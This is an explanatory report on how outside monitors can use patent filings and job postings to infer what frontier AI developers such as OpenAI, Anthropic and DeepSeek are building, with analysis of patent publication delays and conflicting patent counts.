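# Using patent filings and hiring data to track what frontier AI developers are building

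## What can outsiders learn from patents and job postings?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek are examples. These companies keep most of their plans private, but they routinely put two kinds of document in public view. They file patents, which give a company the right to stop others from exploiting an invention, and which patent offices publish. They also advertise jobs, since it is hard to recruit a specialist without explaining roughly what the work is. Using such records to work out what a company is up to is nothing new: WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists intelligence on competitors' future direction among the ordinary uses of patent information. It is less clear how much the records can teach a monitor about frontier AI. (A monitor here is anyone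 outside a developer who tracks what it is building, such as a government institute, an evaluator, a researcher or a journalist.)

### Models that outsiders cannot see

Monitors have to rely on inference because developers have stronger models than the ones they release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Outsiders can see some of this power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate hundreds of mathematical proofs. But the companies chose to publish these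 results, and each shows only the minimum that some hidden model can do in mathematics. It doesn't show how much more the model can do there, or how capable it is at other tasks, such as hacking.

Developers normally take some time to release a model after building it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some future models could stay internal permanently. Mills describes a debate inside both companies about reserving frontier models for internal use. Outsiders would then have no release to test, but they would still have reason to care because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping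 a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Developers could tell outsiders more, and new rules push them to do so. Maheshwari and colleagues point to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all call for reports on the risks of using models internally. Those reports cover safeguards and remaining risks, not product plans, and Maheshwari and colleagues would have developers send some of the content to regulators in confidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes outside oversight of internally used models as limited and guidance on what to disclose as scarce. Monitors can read patents and job postings without anyone's permission, although the developer still writes both.

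### Four things a monitor might want to know

"What is the company building?" is really several questions, and good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

A monitor may want to know about capabilities, products, inputs and organisation. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as prove a theorem, find a flaw in a piece of software or work unaided for a day. Products are what a company sells, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a device. A model can easily have a capability that no product offers. The model behind the Riemann proof, for example, had a striking capability but was in no public product. Inputs include chips, data centres, data and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises). Organisation covers which teams exist, how big they are, where they are based and how the company divides its people between research, engineering and sales.

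A single job posting can reveal more about a developer's organisation and inputs than about its capabilities. In *Research Engineer, Universes*, Anthropic seeks engineers for a team that trains models on long, difficult tasks in realistic settings. The posting shows that a team of that name exists within the research division and that Anthropic builds its own training environments. On capabilities, it states only that Anthropic wants models that can handle interruptions and keep track of context over long interactions. It gives no score or date and does not identify the model in training, so a reader cannot tell whether the team had nearly succeeded or had barely begun.

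Counts of job postings are also more informative about some things than others. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found 21 open roles at OpenAI connected with designing its own chips, and none at Anthropic. These counts are informative about inputs but much less so about the size of OpenAI's chip team. As they point out, a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one listing might yield ten hires or none.

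Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) ran into the problem on a larger scale. Until May 2026 it operated PARAT, a public tool that combined patents, research papers and workforce data for hundreds of companies. PARAT's documentation describes these measures as "imperfect proxies" and warns users not to draw strong conclusions about a company's AI capabilities from the tool alone.

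### What a patent document contains

A patent lets its holder exclude others from using an invention commercially, in the countries that granted the patent and generally for no more than 20 years from filing. In return, the public gets a technical document in a fairly standard format. According to WIPO, its front page lists the applicant, the inventors, the relevant dates and codes that place the invention in a field of technology. Company researchers normally transfer their rights to their employer, which makes the employer the assignee.

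US patent 11,922,550 covers a method for generating images from text. Patent Leaderboard's *Prafulla Dhariwal*, a page listing one inventor's patents, gives four co-inventors for it and the assignee OpenAI OpCo, a legal entity rather than the brand name a monitor might search for. The inventors' names are also useful, since searching for Dhariwal turns up a second OpenAI patent on image generation, with two of the same colleagues.

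The description and the claims follow the front page, and a monitor should read them differently. The US statute, *35 U.S.C §112. Specification* (2011), requires a description clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The claims state what the applicant wants to own, each in a single legalistic sentence. Most of the technical information is in the description, while the claims can cover far more than the company has built. The statute does not require the applicant to be building the invention or to report how well it performs. Many documents also cite earlier patents and papers, but the patent examiner adds some of these citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventors knew of the earlier work.

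Application, publication and grant are separate events. A company can begin with a provisional application, which is cheap, is never examined and cannot become a patent by itself, according to *Get ready to apply*, a guide from the US patent office (USPTO). If the company files a full application within 12 months, that application can claim the provisional application's filing date. The earliest filing date that an application can claim is its priority date. The USPTO generally publishes the full application 18 months after that date, whether or not it has decided to grant the patent, according to a notice on its publication system.

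An examiner checks whether the invention is new, useful and non-obvious. Examiners often reject claims at first, and the applicant then amends them or argues back until the office grants or refuses the patent. The applicant cannot add new information after filing, so the description shows what the company was willing to disclose on the filing date, even if the document is published much later. The claims, however, may change between publication and grant. Unlike an application, which shows what the company asked for, a grant means that an examiner judged the invention to have met the legal tests.

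A patent family is all the filings, in one or more countries, that cover the same invention. A company that files for one invention in the United States, Japan and South Korea has three filings in one family, so counting filings would triple its apparent output. ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, the dataset behind the Georgetown tool, counts each family once and treats it as granted if any of its filings has been granted.

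### What a job posting contains, and who collects it

OpenAI's job posting for a *Camera Software Engineer, Consumer Devices* includes the usual descriptions of the team and role, duties, required and preferred qualifications, location and salary range ($293,000 to $325,000, plus equity). The duties are the most informative part. The engineer will get new camera sensors working on prototype and production circuit boards, write the low-level software that controls them, and make video capture reliable over long periods. A company that sold only a chatbot would not need this engineer, so a reader can be fairly confident that OpenAI was working on a device with a camera, though the posting doesn't include its price or launch date.

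Titles are a weaker guide. The camera job becomes "Camera Firmware Engineer" in the body of its own posting. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), the body text likewise describes an "ML Systems Engineer". (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

Postings usually appear first on the employer's careers page. Anthropic's page uses recruiting software from Greenhouse, which also provides a machine-readable record of each job's department, offices and dates. According to its record, the reinforcement learning job was first published on 14 October 2025 and updated on 21 August 2026. Ten months is a long time for one vacancy. Anthropic may have struggled to fill it, hired several people through it, or left it up to collect applicants, but outsiders can't tell which from the record.

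Copies of job postings then spread to other sites. OpenAI's *Camera ISP Software Engineer, Consumer Devices* (2025) appeared on the job board of the investment firm Stripes, dated 23 December 2025. Khosla Ventures, another investor, carried the same posting on its board, with a notice that the job no longer accepts applications. Someone tracking both boards who counted each posting would count the same job twice.

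Commercial data companies collect job postings at scale. One of the main ones is Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, whose data go back to 2007, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass)*. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company draws on more than 220,000 current and historical sources, using programs that copy postings from job boards and company sites. It publishes new postings within 36 hours for sites it collects daily. It treats matching advertisements found within 60 days as a single posting, which removes up to 80% of them as duplicates, and extracts up to 70 fields from each remaining posting.

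Lightcast built this process to study labour markets, and some of its choices are awkward for anyone watching a single company:

- It simplifies job titles. Its own example is "Data Science Manager, Messenger" at Facebook, which becomes "Data Science Manager". The word it drops is the name of the product.
- It generally files a subsidiary's postings under the parent company, which would probably fold Google DeepMind into Google.
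- It expires any advertisement after 120 days at most. Anthropic's ten-month posting would have dropped out by mid-February 2026, unless Lightcast had picked up a fresh copy and counted it as new.
- It reclassifies its whole history every four weeks, so a chart of AI hiring made last year may not match the same chart made today.

Someone tracking a few developers may therefore do better with the original text of the job postings, which is free on the companies' careers pages. Lightcast is useful for comparing those developers with the wider market.

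Public LinkedIn profiles are a related source, which firms such as Revelio Labs compile to estimate who works at a company and in what role. ETO cautions that users write their own profiles and that coverage outside the United States is weak.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists who study recessions sort signals of this kind into leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator changes before the thing it is used to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The Conference Board (2022), a business research group, describes leading indicators as series that tend to change direction before the business cycle does. It adds that no single series is ideal, so analysts look for patterns across groups of them.

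Whether a record is a leading or lagging indicator depends on which of its dates a monitor uses. OpenAI published a paper on its image-generation method, *Hierarchical text-conditional image generation with CLIP latents*, on 13 April 2022. The patent of almost the same title was issued on 5 March 2024, so anyone who waited for the grant learned of the method nearly 23 months after readers of the paper did. The grant was a lagging indicator, though the earlier filing might have been a leading one if outsiders had been able to see it.

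### Five tests for a signal

*Indicators* (2012), a set of Pherson Associates training slides for intelligence analysts, lists five qualities of a good indicator: observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Corporate records call for a slightly different list, because timing matters so much and the company being observed produces the evidence. The tests below are lead time, coverage, specificity, error rate and difficulty of faking. A source can pass a test for products but fail it for capabilities, so each test has to be applied to the two separately.

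Lead time is the release date minus the date the signal became public. A job posting in January for a product released in September has a lead time of eight months. If the signal came after the release, the lead time is negative. If the developer never releases the model, a monitor needs some other event to measure to, such as first internal use.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that leaves any trace in the record. It can differ greatly between companies. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* gives 682 US filings on AI for Samsung in 2025 and seven for Anthropic, a ratio that is unlikely to reflect how much AI research each company does. Job postings also cover hiring unevenly. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy statistics in four English-speaking countries and found that they matched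 considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. A closer match on those last two would be more useful for tracking AI developers, because the kind of work matters more than its location.

Specificity is how far a signal narrows down what the company is doing. For job postings, it means how much the text conveys about the project and the work beyond a list of skills. Pherson Associates define an indicator of an event as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without that event. In terms of probability, a signal's strength depends on the ratio of the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is true to the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor gives a 10% chance that a developer is building a camera device, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company building one is nine times as likely to advertise for a camera-driver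 engineer as a company that isn't, seeing that posting changes the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. A posting that asks for Python is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the estimate at about 10%.

Error rate is how often the inference from a signal turns out to be wrong, for example because the developer cancels the project or the monitor misreads the text. Measuring it requires predictions that have deadlines and are specific enough to be proved wrong, along with a record of every prediction, including those that turned out to be wrong. An error rate can't be calculated from a list of successes picked out afterwards. Projects that leave no trace are failures of coverage, which is a separate test.

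The cost of faking is what a developer would have to spend or give up to produce a misleading signal or suppress a true one. A patent applicant has to pay fees, usually hire a lawyer, and disclose the invention. A misleading job posting is easy to write, but it attracts the wrong applicants, and a vague one may fail to attract the right ones. This test matters more once a developer knows somebody is watching. As Pherson Associates put it, "Targets learn your indicators and adapt", and a developer can reword a careers page in an afternoon.

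## How soon after an invention does its patent filing become visible?

Lead time is the easiest of the five tests to apply to patents because the law sets most of the dates. An application normally becomes public 18 months after its priority date. By then, an AI developer has usually published a paper on the invention, released a product that uses it, or both.

### The US timetable

Some of the delay can come before a company files. Under section 102 of the US patent statute, an inventor's own disclosure doesn't count against an application filed within a year of it. A developer can therefore publish a paper, see how the method fares, and file in the United States eleven months later, although early disclosure can forfeit rights elsewhere.

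The developer then files, perhaps starting with a provisional application, which the patent office never publishes. The patent statute, *35 USC 122* on the site OpenJurist, requires the office to keep applications confidential at first and to publish each one promptly after 18 months "from the earliest filing date for which a benefit is sought". If the developer started with a provisional, the 18 months run from the provisional's filing date. Waiting the full 12 months allowed before filing the full application therefore doesn't keep the invention secret any longer, because the office will publish the application about six months after receiving it.

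The grace period adds delay. If a developer files a year after publishing its own paper and the application is published on the ordinary schedule, the application appears 30 months after the paper.

An applicant can also ask the office not to publish. According to USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must make the request when it files the application, and must certify that it has not filed and will not file for the same invention anywhere that requires publication at 18 months. An applicant that is undecided about filing abroad can't certify this. One that later decides to file abroad must either withdraw the request first or notify the office within 45 days after filing there. If the request stays in place, the office keeps the application confidential until it grants the patent. If the applicant abandons the application before then, the public may never see it.

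Most applicants who could request secrecy don't. The United States introduced 18-month publication for applications filed from late November 2000. About half of the patents filed between then and the end of 2005, and granted by mid-2012, had foreign counterparts. Among the other half, about 85% of applicants accepted publication before grant. Secrecy was more common in computers and communications, the field closest to AI, where large US companies chose it for 16.6% of their patents, or nearly a quarter of those they did not also file abroad. Applicants also abandoned about 514,000 applications from the same years. About 48,000 of these (9.3%) carried a request for secrecy and never became public by the normal route.

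Secrecy matters less to monitors if companies hide only their minor inventions, and the evidence on whether large US companies do so is mixed. Their secret patents from 2001 drew about 9 citations in ten years, against 12.8 for those they filed only in the United States and let the office publish. But the companies paid to renew 86% of the secret patents at seven and a half years, against 76% of the others. These figures are two decades old, so they are only a rough guide to what frontier AI developers do.

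### Fast grants and secrecy orders

A patent also becomes public when it is granted, and applicants can pay extra for the USPTO's Track One programme, which aims to reach a final decision within about a year. Ordinary examination is slower. Gillham's *OpenAI Patent List* gives an industry average of 24 months from application to grant, while *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, gives three to five years.

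OpenAI's patents have moved much faster than that. IPKat found some that were granted nine or ten months after filing, and Gillham calculated an average of 11 months. Track One would explain that speed, but the dates alone don't show whether OpenAI used it. A monitor could check this, because the office makes its correspondence with the applicant public when it grants a patent. IPKat suspects that OpenAI wants patents it can enforce or use as bargaining chips.

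Fast grants let monitors see filings sooner. Eight of the nine granted patents on Gillham's list carry the code B1, which means that the office had not published the application before granting the patent. The quickest grant took eight and a half months. OpenAI filed that application, which covers redrawing part of an image, on 30 August 2023 and received the patent on 14 May 2024. Unless the application had an earlier priority date, the office would ordinarily have published it at the end of February 2025.

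The government can also block publication. Under section 181 of the statute, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. PolicyRisk's *Confidential Status of Applications; Publication of Patent Applications*, a summary of section 122, lists applications under secrecy orders among those the office does not publish. The office may not disclose international applications under such orders either, according to USPTO's *Confidential Nature of International Applications*.

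A private monitor can't tell whether an application is under a secrecy order or was never filed, but the US government can. Its defence agencies may see some sensitive filings long before the 18 months are up.

### Europe and China

The European Patent Office also publishes at 18 months, and applicants there can't opt out. The larger difference is that Europe has no general grace period. A paper the inventor published before filing normally rules out a European patent, so a developer that wants one has to file first. A European application in a patent family is therefore a hint that the first filing came before the paper.

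China also publishes applications at 18 months by default, and its narrow six-month grace period covers only limited cases, such as disclosures at certain exhibitions and academic meetings. But applicants in China can request early publication, and many do, because full examination doesn't begin until the application is public. A filing by a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could therefore become public within months. Most applications filed through the international patent treaty also become public soon after 18 months, according to the USPTO.

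### A rule for lead time

These rules boil down to a short calculation. Let P be the priority date, G the grant date and R the date on which the developer releases the product or model. The filing becomes visible on date V:

- V = the earlier of P + 18 months and G, if the applicant accepts publication
- V = G, if the applicant declines publication
- Lead time = R − V

Patent applications are ordinarily published 18 months after the first filing, so they give advance warning only if the company files more than 18 months before release. A long project doesn't guarantee this, because the company may file near the end. A faster grant makes the filing public sooner, but at OpenAI's average of 11 months from filing to grant, the company would still have to file more than 11 months before release.

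### Four patents against their papers and products

The table applies the rule to four well-known inventions. The lead over a paper is calculated like the lead over a product, but with the paper's date in place of R.

| Invention | Filing | Paper | Visible (V) | Lead over paper | Lead over product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Q-learning (DeepMind) | 8 October 2013 | December 2013 | 8 April 2015 | about −16 months | no product |
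| Transformer (Google) | 23 May 2017 | 12 June 2017 | 23 November 2018 | −17 months | +11 months (BERT in Google Search) |
| Image generation (OpenAI) | 30 March 2023 | 13 April 2022 | 5 March 2024 | −23 months | about −23 months (DALL·E 2) |
| Language models trained on code (OpenAI) | 23 May 2023, probably with an earlier provisional | 7 July 2021 | January to June 2024 | −30 to −35 months | at least −30 months (GitHub Copilot) |

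Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to act through trial and error. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used it to train a network on seven Atari games from raw pixels. The related patent filing has a priority date of 8 October 2013, about two months before the paper (European Patent Office, *Methods and Apparatus for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The application was due to become public in April 2015, and the US patent was granted on 13 June 2017 (Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, *Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning*, 2017).

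This application's abstract describes a technique that the 2013 paper didn't use, in which one network is trained towards targets that come from a second network, a copy of the first. DeepMind's researchers described the technique in a *Nature* paper in February 2015, which Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) announced with results on 49 games. The patent application came out some weeks later. If the patent office had published the full application on the day DeepMind filed it, 5 December 2013, outsiders would have had the idea more than a year before the *Nature* paper. Because of the 18-month delay, the paper came out first.

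Google first filed for a patent on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, 20 days before its researchers released their paper. A later patent in the family, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), lists the dates on its front pages. In August 2017, Uszkoreit's *Transformer* explained the design to a general audience. The filing became public on 29 November 2018, six days later than expected under the rule, according to the Canadian record, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Patent 3144674 Summary* (2023). The first US grant followed on 22 October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*.

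The Transformer is the only entry in the table with a positive lead time. In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT, a language model built on the Transformer, for 10% of its English-language searches, according to Devopedia's *Transformer Neural Network Architecture*. The patent application became public about 11 months before that announcement, but the paper came out 28 months before it, so anyone who had read the paper would have gained little from the application. It's easy to get a positive lead time by choosing a late enough product, so the number matters only if the filing contains something that outsiders couldn't already read elsewhere.

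OpenAI filed its image-generation patent on 30 March 2023, according to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Casey Chu*. That was 351 days after the paper and two weeks before the one-year grace period ended. After granting the patent, the office published a continuation, a further application based on the same description, on 3 October 2024. This was almost exactly 18 months after the first filing, which fits a priority date of 30 March 2023. The fast grant made the patent public nearly seven months sooner than ordinary publication would have, but nearly two years after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, the product built on the method.

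The code patent took even longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems on which GPT-3 scored zero. A version of Codex was already running in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. OpenAI filed its full patent application 22 months after the paper, in May 2023. The patent was granted on 11 June 2024. Its kind code, B2, shows that the application had been published before the grant, and the publication number shows that this happened in 2024. Without an earlier priority date, the application would normally have stayed confidential until November 2024, so OpenAI had probably filed a provisional application in 2022.

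That patent, US 12,008,341, covers models that describe code in ordinary language. A companion patent covers writing code, which most people would associate with Copilot. The patent office didn't grant it until 13 August 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ilya Sutskever*.

All four inventions are famous and had papers, so they're a poor guide to inventions that a developer keeps to itself. OpenAI's patent on connecting a chatbot to outside software is closer to a best case, because the filing was prompt and the grant was fast. OpenAI filed it on 20 March 2023, the same month it announced plugins for ChatGPT, and the patent appeared when it was granted on 5 March 2024, almost a year after the announcement.

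### The same delay in worldwide counts

Counts of tens of thousands of patents show a delay similar to that of the single patents, which might be unrepresentative. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) sorts patent families by the type of model they mention in their titles, abstracts or claims, and counts each family in the year of its first publication. One type is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. GANs were the dominant way to generate images before diffusion models, which most current image generators use.

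In 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, WIPO counted 2,370 new patent families on GANs and 881 on large language models. GANs would have seemed nearly three times as important to anyone judging by that year's patents. By 2025 the order had reversed, with more than 14,100 families on language models and 5,245 on GANs. Families on diffusion models rose from 441 to nearly 4,000 over the same two years.

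The publication delay explains part of this. Most families that became public in 2023 would have had priority dates between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. But the delay can't explain all of it, because OpenAI had published its Codex paper by July 2021, and applicants still filed more on GANs than on language models over the following year. Thousands of companies and universities file AI patents, and they took up language models well after the frontier developers did. A worldwide count therefore lags the frontier developers by the time most of the industry takes to follow them, plus 18 months of confidentiality. Changes in the labels applicants use also affect the counts.

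Growth rates showed the shift to language models better than totals did. WIPO says its 2024 report had already noted the rapid rise of language-model patents and the slowing of GAN filings. But even that report came out more than a year after ChatGPT.

The delay also limits how recent the filings in a new patent report can be. WIPO's update covers publications up to the end of 2025, so apart from early publications and fast grants, it can include almost nothing first filed after mid-2024. It therefore excludes most applications that followed OpenAI's release in late 2024 of o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. The delay hides even large filing campaigns. The Japanese company SoftBank became the largest holder of generative AI patents, with nearly 3,000 families. According to WIPO, it filed virtually all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025.

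### When a filing could still come first

Frontier developers now release models every few months, so an 18-month delay before publication is very long. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and o1 in 2024, for example. If a developer releases a new model every four months and files a patent application on a training method six months before releasing the model that uses it, the application will become public a year after that release, when two or three newer models will be out. Even if the patent is granted in 11 months, it will appear five months after the release. Developers use models internally for weeks or months before release, but that period is much too short to make up the difference.

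Written Description (2012), a patent law blog, argued that even an 18-month delay limits what researchers can learn from patents about cutting-edge technology. It suggested publishing applications much earlier by default, with a right to opt out. Under such a rule, the deep Q-learning application might have been published early enough to be informative.

Patent filings are more likely to give early warning of slow projects, most of which involve hardware. If a company files on a chip design three years before the chip goes into use, the application becomes public 18 months before that use begins. The same timing applies to consumer devices, cooling systems and anything else that needs factories and suppliers. A monitor would learn about inputs or products this way, but very little about what the next model can do.

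Even hardware filings don't always become public before the product is announced, because companies may not file until the design is nearly finished. In May 2015, Google filed a provisional application on the processor behind its first TPU, its own chip for running neural networks. It was already using the chip in its data centres that year and announced it in May 2016. The patent application became public that November, six months after the announcement.

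If a company uses a training method only on internal models and never announces it, a patent application may also be the first public description of the method, however late it appears. This would require the company to patent the method rather than keep it secret.

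## What do frontier AI developers patent, and what do they keep secret?

OpenAI's patents mostly cover features customers can see, and none of the public ones explains how it trained its main language models. Anthropic files for even fewer patents. Published patent counts can also mislead monitors because they mix different kinds of record and, in DeepSeek's case, miss the company's patents altogether.

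### The counts for 2025

The patent-data company IFI CLAIMS supplied the company counts that Axios reported. Its own report, IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026), adds worldwide figures.

| Developer | US applications, 2025 | Worldwide applications, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | none found | none found |
| DeepSeek | none found | none found |

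Google's figures cover AI patents from the whole company, so they are weak evidence about Google DeepMind in particular. They may also omit some of DeepMind's filings, because the previous edition, IFI CLAIMS's *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*, ranked DeepMind separately from Google.

IFI CLAIMS describes these as applications filed in 2025, but they are probably applications published in 2025. It counted 393,344 US applications across all technologies that year, according to the technology news site 9to5Mac. StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO* gives 393,476 published that year, only 132 more. The timing also fits, because IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) announced the year's fall in applications on 13 January 2026, when most applications filed in 2025 were still confidential.

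If the AI counts work the same way, they are older than they look, and OpenAI's 27 mostly describe work from before mid-2024.

A count of published applications would also miss many of the patents that OpenAI was granted quickly. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by the patent research firm PatentVest, lists 49 filings that OpenAI made itself, 26 of them granted US patents. Sixteen of the 26 carry the code B1, which means the application wasn't published before the grant, so they would appear only in a count of grants.

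### DeepSeek's missing patents

Lu, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DeepSeek and OpenAI*, found 17 published DeepSeek patent applications, in 14 families, by February 2025. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), IFI CLAIMS's press release for the report, wrongly states that DeepSeek holds no patents related to its technology in the United States or worldwide.

The likely cause is that a search for "DeepSeek" can miss patents filed under an affiliate's name. GreyB's *Deepseek Patents* (2025) lists 14 Chinese patents and applications by number, and says all are under the name of an affiliate, which it translates as Hangzhou Magic Square Artificial Intelligence Foundation. IFI CLAIMS had itself found one DeepSeek application a year earlier, filed jointly with related companies, along with 26 patents belonging to those companies.

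At least one more application seems to have become public in 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek files patent for smarter more efficient AI data collection* (2025) describes a system that predicts which undiscovered web pages are worth downloading, so that a crawler collects better training data with less traffic. TechNode reported on 2 April that DeepSeek had filed the application that day, but it was probably published that day rather than filed, because outsiders can't normally read an application before publication.

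DeepSeek's filings cover ways to move data between the chips in a cluster, read files from distributed storage, schedule jobs, and resume a training run after an interruption. By GreyB's count, the affiliate filed six of the 14 in 2021 and 2022, before DeepSeek was founded in 2023. The three from 2021 must have been public by about mid-2023, so anyone following the affiliate could have learned, more than a year before DeepSeek's models became famous, that the group was building software for training on large clusters. The titles don't indicate how good those models would be.

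IFI CLAIMS found no patents for xAI, but that isn't conclusive because it missed DeepSeek's patents. Having none is more plausible for xAI, though, since its founder, Elon Musk, has said that "patents are for the weak".

### Why the totals for OpenAI disagree

Published patent totals for OpenAI range from 35 to 140. WIPO gives 35 filings for late 2025. *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by the patent consultancy Lumenci, gives 58 patents in September 2025, and GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2026) gives 140. The table shows what each source appears to count.

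| Source | Date | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | February 2025 | 35 | published applications, in 21 families |
| Lumenci | September 2025 | 58 | grants and applications, in 38 families; 24 active grants |
| WIPO | late 2025 | 35 | "filings", probably families |
| PatentVest | July 2026 | 69 | 49 of OpenAI's own filings and 20 acquired ones |
| GreyB | 2026 | 140 | grants and applications, in 75 families; 46 grants |

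Most of the disagreement between the counts arises because some sources count patent families and others count individual documents. WIPO's count of 35 is close to Lumenci's 38 families. GreyB's 140 documents reduce to 75 families, which is close to PatentVest's 69 entries. The remaining growth in the counts comes from newly published filings and acquisitions.

Acquired patents can make a company's patent history misleading. PatentVest traces 16 of OpenAI's patents to Rain, a chip start-up, and four to Rockset, a database company, and dates OpenAI's own earliest filing to mid-2022. GreyB's yearly figures for OpenAI begin in 2018, so a reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI itself had been filing patents since then.

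The vendors' analyses also contain errors that a monitor can catch by reading them closely:

- GreyB gives a second total further down the same page, of 110 patents in 58 families.
- Lumenci counts only one acquired patent, but its list of OpenAI's most-cited patents includes two from Rockset.
- PatentVest calls its 69 entries families, but it lists the US and international versions of some inventions separately. It says the 69 cover 34 to 36 distinct inventions. Going by its own descriptions, that is about right for OpenAI's 49 filings but too low once the 20 acquired ones are added.

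Anthropic's total is even more misleading. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 Anthropic patents in September 2025, three more than OpenAI had on the same day, but Anthropic had acquired 60 of them. According to PatentVest, patent office records list IBM on the oldest patent families, some of which date from 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

Both firms treat one patent, for an agent that operates software through the screen, as Anthropic's own. It has a priority date of 20 March 2024 and was granted on 12 August 2025, about ten months after Anthropic launched its computer-use feature. Even this patent's origin needs checking against the patent office's ownership records, because an application sold before publication can first appear under the buyer's name. The same problem could affect the seven applications that IFI CLAIMS attributes to Anthropic.

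### What OpenAI patents

WIPO describes OpenAI's patents as product-level inventions in interfaces, code, images and text editing. PatentVest's longer list is broadly similar, but also includes memory, agents and services OpenAI sells to software developers.

One patent covers a model that writes code, runs it in a sealed environment, reads any error message and tries again. A patent application on agents describes a nearly invisible window that sits over whatever program the user has open. The window sends a screenshot to the model, receives an instruction such as where to click, and passes the click to the program underneath. A small second model checks whether the click will hit the intended button. Another application covers ChatGPT's memory, including reinforcement learning to teach the model which facts about a user to keep.

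A patent can legally cover much less than it describes. IPKat quotes in full a claim from OpenAI's text-editing patent. The claimed method starts from an empty prompt, generates text according to the user's instructions, replaces part of that text after further instructions, and then trains the model further using the output. A rival infringes only by doing all of this, so an editing tool that skipped the extra training would fall outside the claim. IPKat nonetheless found the scope of OpenAI's early patents "remarkably broad", while one of its readers thought the term "user instructions" was too vague for a European patent.

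These filings closely track products, but they give little warning of launches because of the usual publication delay. OpenAI filed a patent application on Canvas, its side-by-side editor, three days before launching it. Four of its video filings have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before it announced its video model Sora.

Two of OpenAI's filings cover longer-term work. One covers personal assistants that negotiate with other people's assistants, and PatentVest found no matching OpenAI product as of July 2026. The other covers a way to connect a processor to more memory chips than the usual distance limits allow, which is good evidence that OpenAI was designing its own hardware. But that application became public only in 2026, after OpenAI had announced a custom chip with Broadcom in October 2025.

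### What OpenAI leaves out

PatentVest's own list contradicts its claim that OpenAI has no patents on model architecture, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or alignment methods (which shape how the model behaves).

One of the listed patents covers contrastive pre-training, which teaches a model to turn text or code into numbers that represent its meaning. The model trains on pairs of similar items and pairs of different ones, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Adds to its Small Pool of Patent Filings*. OpenAI had published the method in January 2022, in *Text and code embeddings by contrastive pre-training*. Other filings cover the design of Sora, the two-stage design of the image generator DALL·E, and the training of Whisper, a speech model, on about 680,000 hours of audio. The text-editing claim that IPKat quotes even includes a step for "aligning the language model".

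PatentVest also gives OpenAI too much credit for foresight. It highlights an April 2023 filing on training models to use a keyboard and mouse, made about two years before computer use became a competitive product category. The method trains a small model to work out which actions a person took in a video, uses it to label many online videos, and trains a second model on those videos. OpenAI had already described this method in its June 2022 paper on Video PreTraining, where it taught a model to play Minecraft. The filing protected published research and wasn't necessarily a plan for an office assistant.

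A narrower version of PatentVest's claim holds up. OpenAI has patented training methods and designs for specialised models, several of which it had already published, but its public patents don't explain how it built GPT-4 or trained its reasoning models. For example, one application concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. According to PatentVest's description, it covers how the service discards the private reasoning and how a cheaper model writes the summary that users see. It doesn't cover how OpenAI trained the model to reason well, which someone monitoring capabilities would most want to know.

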